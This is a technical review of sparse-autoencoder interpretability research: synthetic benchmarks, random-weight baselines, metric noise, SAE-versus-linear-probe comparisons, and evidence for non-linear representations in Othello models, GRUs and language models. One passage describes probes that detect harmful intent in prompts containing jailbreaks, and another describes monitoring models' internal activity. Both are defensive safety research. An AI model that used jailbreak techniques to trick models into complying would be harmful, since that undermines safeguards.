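- The SAE misses the same share of features in the language model as in the benchmark.
- The feature is about as common, and overlaps with others about as much, as the benchmark features behind the miss rate.
- The researcher trained both SAEs with equally good recipes.
- If the SAE did learn the feature, the researcher's search would find it. In the benchmark, a computer compares atoms with the true directions, but on a real model the researcher has to rely on labels or descriptions.

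### How closely a benchmark resembles a model

The most important assumption, and the hardest to check, is that the benchmark resembles the model. In the TopK experiments, changing only the frequencies reduced the largest possible change in the odds from 1,000 to 1.75. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap to match a language model, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

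The main evidence offered for the resemblance is that SAEs behave similarly on the benchmark and in language models. In both, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing tests but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing tests, and labelled probes beat SAEs. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and raising L0, the number of active latents, improves recall but lowers precision. Some of these similarities are weak evidence that the data are alike. For example, allowing more latents to be active would probably raise recall and lower precision on almost any dataset.

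The rankings also vary within the benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of the four types they tested and TopK had the highest. Their results do not contradict the original ones, because they used different training settings and a slightly different measure, but they do make the benchmark's agreement with language models less impressive.

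Success on synthetic data has also transferred poorly to real activations. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage disappeared there, with partly random, frozen versions staying competitive with fully trained ones. BeFOND's advantage shrank. With 524,000 latents, it was 78.9% accurate at detecting labelled properties in Gemma-2-2B using one latent at a time, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. Either the synthetic data lack something important about real activations, or the real tests are too crude to show the improvement.

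SynthSAEBench lacks the large, nearly constant dimensions that Simon and colleagues linked to dead latents. Its constant vector has a length of only 0.5, while the average activation has a length of 28. An SAE could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail on a model with such outliers. Simon and colleagues made the size of the outlier adjustable in their own synthetic dataset, which has 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the same option would be easy to add to larger benchmarks.

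### Benchmarks for rival hypotheses

A benchmark that assumes the linear representation hypothesis can measure how often a method misses linear features, but it cannot test the hypothesis. Testing it requires a second benchmark in which the hypothesis is false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building synthetic models under several hypotheses, training SAEs on each, and checking which model's SAEs behave most like those trained on language models.

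They suggest two alternatives. In one, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, representations form shapes with flat sides and corners because of the softmax operation inside transformers. The generator could imitate this by letting sibling features share a fixed total in varying proportions, instead of switching on only one of them. In the other, a feature is a curve or surface, such as a circle for the days of the week.

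Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that recovery is hard to score in the second case. If seven latents each cover one part of a circle, it is unclear whether the SAE has found the feature. But researchers can compare the hypotheses without a recovery score, using anything they can also measure on a language model, such as how the error changes as SAEs get wider or how many features two training runs share.

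The most useful measurements give different results on benchmarks with linear features and benchmarks with curved ones. If both kinds of feature lead to a gap between SAEs and probes, finding that gap in Gemma does not favour either. The persistent nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found may be more informative, but nobody knows whether SAEs would also produce it on purely linear data with realistic correlations and hierarchy. Training SAEs of increasing width on SynthSAEBench, and on a version with curved features, would help answer that.

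Each benchmark also has many settings, and with enough adjustment either one might imitate a language model. Researchers could guard against this by choosing settings that match one group of measurements, then comparing the benchmarks on other measurements.

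## Random baselines and stress tests on real models

Without known features to compare against, researchers judge SAEs for language models by indirect scores, such as how well a short description of a latent predicts when it activates. They can check such a score by applying it to an SAE that had little chance to learn the features. If that SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score is not evidence that an SAE has recovered the features.

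### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines of this kind:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random vectors that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that the encoder reads are random and never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms start as random vectors and can move a little. After each training step, the researchers pull back any atom whose cosine with its starting direction has dropped below 0.8.

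They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B (73,728 latents) and one layer of Llama-3-8B (131,072 latents). They measured explained variance and three other scores.

For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent after seeing texts that strongly activate it. A second copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Half do, so random guessing scores 0.5. For probing, a classifier predicts a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from the one latent that best separates the examples. For editing, the researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's answers should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

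Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures do not all come from the same baseline. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
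|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAEs at probing but was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder showed the opposite pattern. Across all layers and SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds per SAE, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest.

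The frozen decoder in the table also uses some information about the activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew its atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the atoms tend to point in the directions where activations vary most. With atoms drawn uniformly from all directions, explained variance was 0.43 and one-latent probing accuracy was 0.67.

Still, an accuracy of 0.67 with random atoms is high. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will match any given concept by chance. Even in the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and one latent's description was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

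The editing results are harder to interpret because even a failed SAE can score almost 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed exactly at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. This is presumably because an edit that does nothing gets full credit for leaving other facts unchanged. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51. The baselines came close to the trained SAEs on these two layers mainly because none of the SAEs could edit the model well.

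### The lazy-training conjecture

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of its training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its atoms had barely moved from their random starting directions by then. After 10%, the cosine similarities between the atoms and their starting directions were still concentrated around 0.8.

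Korznikov and colleagues conjecture, but do not claim to have confirmed, that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which a network greatly reduces its loss through small adjustments to its random starting weights. If so, the SAE would reconstruct activations by choosing well among nearly random atoms, without finding the model's own directions.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen atom therefore has practically no chance of matching that feature exactly. They conclude that the good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

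But an atom can still partly align with a feature. Keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows it to rotate 37 degrees, so an atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this space. The encoder is also trained freely, so a latent could detect the feature accurately even though its atom is mostly random.

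A stricter limit on how far atoms can move makes a better baseline. Korznikov and colleagues required each atom to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, so an atom that started perpendicular to a feature could reach a cosine of only 0.31 with that feature. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. This is good evidence that the probing and editing scores depend little on where the atoms point, but weaker evidence about how ordinary SAEs train.

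A more direct test of the conjecture would subtract the starting direction from each trained atom and compare the remainders across seeds. If the remainders matched each other, or matched the directions of labelled probes, the small movements would contain learned features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs but randomised the language model. They copied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, giving each copy random weights with the same mean and variance as the original's. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but replaced the input vector for each token (a word or part of a word) with fresh noise at each occurrence.

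They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and use each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated that latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance.

A random network can score well because it still responds consistently to each token. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum, h = Az, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is

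Wh = (WA)z

which has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. Real layers are not linear, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random non-linear layers also seemed to preserve sparse structure, and sometimes to add to it. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore be right that a sparse linear code exists. The code just describes the text, and the network has learned nothing.

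Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, which did separate trained models from random ones. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed low in random models because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, and that chess may be a special case because a useful concept such as a knight fork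 need not be rare, whereas most words are. Their criticism is therefore strongest for large language models. It concerns average scores, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

Each baseline rules out a different interpretation of a high score:

| Baseline that scores as well as the original | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | that the atoms match the model's directions |
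| Frozen encoder | that training taught the latents what to detect |
| Soft-frozen decoder | that the atoms moved far from their random starts |
| Random network | that the features result from the model's training |

### How reliable the scores are

A tie with a random baseline can also mean that the score is too noisy to show a real difference. Chanin evaluated one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds to measure how much common scores vary when the SAE stays the same. For a researcher to trust a difference between two single evaluations at 95% confidence, it must be at least about 3.9 times the standard deviation of those five results.

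The last column below gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC of the SAEs' atoms in Chanin's synthetic tests. Those tests could not include interpretability and editing scores, which need real text or a real model.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 with 5 datasets, 0.004 with 113 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
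| Interpretability | 0.016 | unknown |
| Editing | 0.004 | unknown |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than related ones. Its correlation of 0.60 may be misleading, because the correlation was even higher (0.71) for features so rare that Chanin did not expect the SAEs to have learned them. On Gemma, the score also fell as SAEs trained for longer. Even at its standard setting of 10 latents, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

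SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.029 lower in probing than trained SAEs, which is less than the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference in a single evaluation with five datasets. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but retraining an SAE adds further variation, with a standard deviation of 0.026 for trained SAEs. Their probing result on this layer is therefore compatible with either no advantage or a moderate advantage for trained SAEs. Repeating the comparison on 113 datasets would remove most of the evaluation noise.

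Failures can also go unnoticed when flawed SAEs score close to a metric's maximum. In Chanin's synthetic tests, probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the MCC of those SAEs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Average interpretability scores can mislead in a similar way. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an imaginary SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of adjacent words, while a few uninterpretable latents do the rest of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent because most of its latents are easy to describe. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active, which would expose the problem.

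Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each seed.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

Comparing an SAE with labelled probes tests whether the SAE makes known information easier to use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Gemma-2-9B with 113 datasets and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page.

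The researchers built each SAE probe by choosing the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers and fitting a classifier to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe) and a small neural network. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

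They then simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test performance. With plenty of clean, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because using a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

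Smith and colleagues tested one task in more detail, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to trick a model into complying). The final test used prompts from different sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones. A probe on the best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on new ones.

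When a linear probe succeeds and an SAE probe fails on the same activations and labels, a linear function can read the information, so a non-linear representation cannot explain the failure. The most obvious cause is the SAE, but the concept might also be a combination of many of the model's features. A probe limited to 20 latents cannot add up a hundred small contributions the way a linear probe can, even if every latent is correct.

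Smith and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which include the contributions of all its latents. The AUC of these probes was lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The SAE had therefore lost or distorted relevant information, regardless of how many features the concept involves.

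They suggest several reasons for the remaining gap:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or missed some.
- It may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the true signal, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

They guess that several of these contributed. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own tests. Doing worse than a probe is therefore weaker evidence of a bad dictionary than losing information in reconstruction.

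### Evidence in favour of SAEs

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a comparable advantage by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

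In 2025, Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported better results on safety-related datasets, using all the latents and converting each to on or off. They compared these results only with those of probes that read a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this conversion made little difference.

SAEs did help both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless from harmful prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training any probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. Where the two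 differed, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. Wrong labels had lowered the AUC of a good latent, though the team could also find those labels using logistic regression.

### Changing one thing at a time

A single negative result might depend on an unlucky setting. Researchers can check this by changing one setting at a time and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

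| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| SAE width, from 16,000 to a million latents | Little effect on probing |
| L0 | Higher values gave better probes |
| SAE type, from the 2023 ReLU version to Matryoshka | A slight improvement, not statistically significant |
| SAE training data, from general text to chat | Closed about half the gap to linear probes |
| Language of the test sentences | A latent's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 |

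The first three rows and the last come from Kantamneni and colleagues, and the fourth from Smith and colleagues.

The chat result is the clearest sign of a problem with the method, because only the SAE changed. Retraining from scratch on chat data worked about as well as continuing to train the existing SAEs. Replacing some old latents with new ones made no clear difference either, so a shortage of free latents probably didn't cause the rest of the gap.

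The effect of L0 also suggests that the method is at fault, and it agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that most public SAEs have too low an L0. This effect makes the result for width less conclusive, because extra latents may not help if too few can be active at once. Changing one setting at a time misses such interactions, so a researcher who suspects one should vary both settings together.

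The last row concerns a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the latent did not respond to the phrase. Calling it a "living room" feature was therefore wrong, although it may be a good feature for the English words. This was part of a wider test on eight datasets with altered inputs, in which logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the altered inputs had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the drop.

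Changing the layer is a different kind of test, because it changes the activations as well as the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for their main experiments because the baselines did best there. That choice is reasonable for a practitioner, but it may slightly favour the baselines, since SAE probes could do best at a different layer.

### When the probe fails too

If a linear probe and an SAE both fail, the result is much less informative. The model may not represent the property at that layer, or may represent it in a form that no linear function can recover. Interference between features can also make a linear probe fail, as with the two features stored in a single number. The researcher may also have bad labels, too few examples, or the wrong version of the feature, as with black and white discs in Othello.

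Some of these explanations are easy to test. The researcher can check a sample of labels by hand, try other layers and token positions, and add training examples until the probe stops improving. The researcher can also train a non-linear probe. If it succeeds, the information is present, but interference may still be why the linear probe failed. If it fails too, the information may be absent, or the probe may have been too weak.

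### Why laboratories changed direction

Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would make SAE research a lower priority. They cited their own results and other negative findings, and argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. They also doubted that models have a set of "true concepts" at all, but their experiments did not test this. They wrote that a linear probe could find a useful direction for harmful intent when current SAEs could not, which was a reason to prefer other tools regardless of why the SAEs failed.

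In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described a broader change at the same laboratory, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that its team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The change was made partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need to monitor their internal activity, and partly because there are a growing number of incidents to investigate.

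These are decisions about which research is most useful, and a laboratory could make them whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true. Anthropic also kept working with SAEs and linear methods. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new type of SAE that averages over turns in a conversation. In the October edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The tool uses a single linear map for each layer, so it requires concepts to be linearly readable, but it does not require activations to be sparse sums of a fixed list of atoms.

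## Evidence that a representation is not linear

A linear method can fail for reasons unrelated to how a network stores information. To show that a representation is non-linear, a researcher has to rule those reasons out, ideally by finding a non-linear description that works where the linear one does not. Researchers have claimed to find non-linear representations of board positions in a model of Othello, symbol sequences in small recurrent networks, and days of the week in language models, and some of these claims have held up much better than others.

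### Othello and the choice of feature

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games.

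They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified 20 to 23% of squares, depending on the layer, compared with about 27 to 29% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

They also showed that the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output changed for a single square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, where the model averaged 0.06 errors with the adjustment and 2.59 without it.

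Neither the non-linear probe's success nor the intervention establishes that the model represents the board position non-linearly. A non-linear probe can also succeed by combining features that are each represented linearly. The intervention shows that the model uses the board position, whatever form it is stored in.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model for each disc's owner (the player about to move or the opponent) instead of its colour. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly.

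| Layer | Colour, linear probe | Colour, non-linear probe | Owner, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Each entry in the owner column probably comes from one layer later than the entries beside it, because the first is 90.9%, while Nanda and colleagues report that a probe at the very start of the network can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. Even if the column is shifted by one row, linear probes for owner are more accurate than non-linear probes for colour at every layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for owner, rising from 90.8% to 99.5%.

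The linear probes for colour failed because they cannot multiply two variables. If black is +1 and white is −1, both for a disc and for the player to move, the product of the two numbers is +1 when the disc belongs to that player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A disc's colour is therefore the product of its owner and the turn. A linear probe can only add owner and turn, and their sum is uncorrelated with their product if all four combinations are equally common. About half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would score about 75%, which is what the linear probes scored. The non-linear probes succeeded because a hidden layer can compute the product.

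Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new description by adding the probe's vectors to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Removing a disc by adding the vector for "empty" left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11. They also found that some attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, attended only to one player's moves.

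The result removes a supposed counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, since the feature the model appears to use is linear. But colour is still not linearly represented under the feature-by-feature definition that Lee and colleagues propose. Nanda and colleagues illustrate how the verdict can depend on the chosen feature by imagining a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this non-linear, while someone working with Newton's law of gravity, which uses the squared distance, might call it linear.

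*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello result to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found the board layout in them with up to 99% accuracy and without labels. This strengthens the case that such models track the board, but the dispute was about whether they represent it linearly.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger case. It studies gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector. The GRUs read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them. When reading ends, the vector has to contain the whole sequence, and researchers can edit it before the network starts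 repeating.

Csordás and colleagues first assumed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace, a set of dimensions that no other position used. They trained a procedure to find the best rotation of the vector and division of the rotated dimensions among positions. They then replaced the values in some positions' dimensions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated exactly the sequence the swap implied. When this failed on smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

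Both methods failed on the smallest networks, so the researchers looked at the networks' gates, which control how much each dimension changes when a new symbol arrives. In a GRU with 1,024 dimensions, the gates closed sharply at different times, leaving each symbol in its own dimensions. In a GRU with 64 dimensions, the gates all closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered at a smaller magnitude than the last. This suggested that the smaller network used magnitude to record a symbol's position.

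A small example shows how such a code works. Let symbol A have the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1), and multiply the scale by 0.4 at each step, the factor Csordás and colleagues use in a toy version. The sequence A, B, A gives

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The first entry is larger, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.16, 0.4), so the second is B. Subtracting (0, 0.4) then leaves (0.16, 0), so the third is A. Because the factor is below one half, the later symbols together never outweigh the current one. The network can subtract each symbol in turn because it receives its own previous output as input. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

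A linear probe can read the first symbol but not the second. Across all eight three-symbol sequences, the second symbol is B when the first entry of the vector is 0 to 0.16, A when it is 0.4 to 0.56, B again at 1 to 1.16, and A at 1.4 to 1.56. No threshold on the first entry separates the As from the Bs, and the second entry adds no information because the two entries always sum to 1.56.

To test this description on the real networks, Csordás and colleagues replaced the symbol at position j by changing the vector from h to

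h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

where each e is a learned vector for a symbol, sⱼ is a learned scale that depends on the position, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The scale has an exponential part and a linear part. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each size of network repeated correctly, first without any intervention and then after each kind.

| Dimensions | No intervention | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
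|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

When the researchers fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

They also checked whether their linear method could work on such small networks at all. They trained control networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating, and so could not remove symbols one at a time. With 64 dimensions, the pair method succeeded on 95% of sequences in the control network, compared with 1% in the original. This suggests that the method rarely misses a linear code in a network of that size, which is the kind of evidence the Othello claim lacked. With 48 dimensions, the method reached only 18% even on the control, so its failure on the original network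 of that size is much less informative.

Probes supported the same conclusion. In the original 64-dimensional networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a probe with a hidden layer only 4%, but a probe designed to remove symbols one at a time recovered 97%. A researcher who had tried only the two standard probes could have concluded that the vector did not contain the sequence.

The case for a nonlinear representation depends on three results together: a linear method works on the control, a magnitude method works on the original, and the gates behave as the magnitude code requires. The magnitude intervention alone would be weak evidence, since it also works on large networks that have separate subspaces. The failed linear interventions alone would not be enough either, because they do not allow for overlapping subspaces, which can occur in superposition.

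These networks are a counterexample to the strong form, but they do not show that representations fail to add. In the toy example, "B in second position" always contributes 0.4 × (0, 1), and the vector is the sum of such contributions. But "B in first position" has the same direction, so an SAE with one atom for B could not distinguish the two by direction. No linear probe can read every position, either. The result counts against the claims that each feature has its own direction and that features are linearly accessible.

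It is unclear how far this extends. A magnitude code suits a network that has to recall items in order, but not one that needs to look up any item at any time. It also saves space, since it represents 270 combinations of symbol and position with 30 directions. The larger GRUs used separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models may face similar pressure to save space because these models store so many features, but the paper did not test any transformers.

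### Circles for days and months

The best-known challenge from language models concerns days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need two or more dimensions. A group of one-dimensional features also occupies several dimensions, so they needed a way to tell such a group from a single multidimensional feature.

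They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and different dog breeds would never be active together. A circle is irreducible because, however one rotates it, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones, so the coordinates are not independent. Both coordinates are also usually non-zero, so they are often active together.

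Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and a high value means that no rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line:

M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here f is the feature's value, the maximum is over all vectors v and offsets c, and ε is 0.1. A low value suggests that the feature is not a set of alternatives.

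To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. The days had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, which means that nearly half of the points fitted in a narrow band, fewer than for a typical group. Out of 1,000 groups, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score. The researchers do not know why they found so few interpretable examples. They acknowledge that their scores measure the degree of irreducibility and leave room for judgement.

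A circle in a plot might play no part in what the model does. The models therefore had to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

For the two more capable models, the researchers trained a probe to map activations onto a circle, then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's. They set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five directions of greatest variation, but that comparison is not quite fair, because replacing only those directions left the rest of the activation intact, and the model could still have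 used information about the original day there.

The circle that the SAE found in Mistral also changed the model's preference between the old and new answers. At layer 8, its effect was slightly weaker than that of a probe trained specifically to find circles (average scores of −2.01 and −2.58, where lower is better). At layer 6, the same SAE plane scored −2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 had almost no effect. The SAE's plane was apparently more robust than the probe's.

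### Can a circle be linear?

Chris Olah of Anthropic replied to an earlier version of this work in July 2024. He argued that the original definition of the hypothesis had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linearity requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circle representing the days of the week can meet both requirements. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and moving outwards along that ray makes the feature stronger without changing which day it represents.

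The circles in GPT-2 fit this description reasonably well. Engels and colleagues note that the radius varies with a feature's intensity, so the full shape resembles a cone. They now agree that the features are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and their paper's title refers only to one-dimensional linearity.

Linear probes would not show anything unusual about a circular representation. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, a probe pointing towards Monday reads 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly when noise is low. The circle is evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis only if that form requires every feature to be one-dimensional. It is consistent with the additive form, which Olah regards as the more important claim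 because without it interpretability researchers would be "back to the drawing board".

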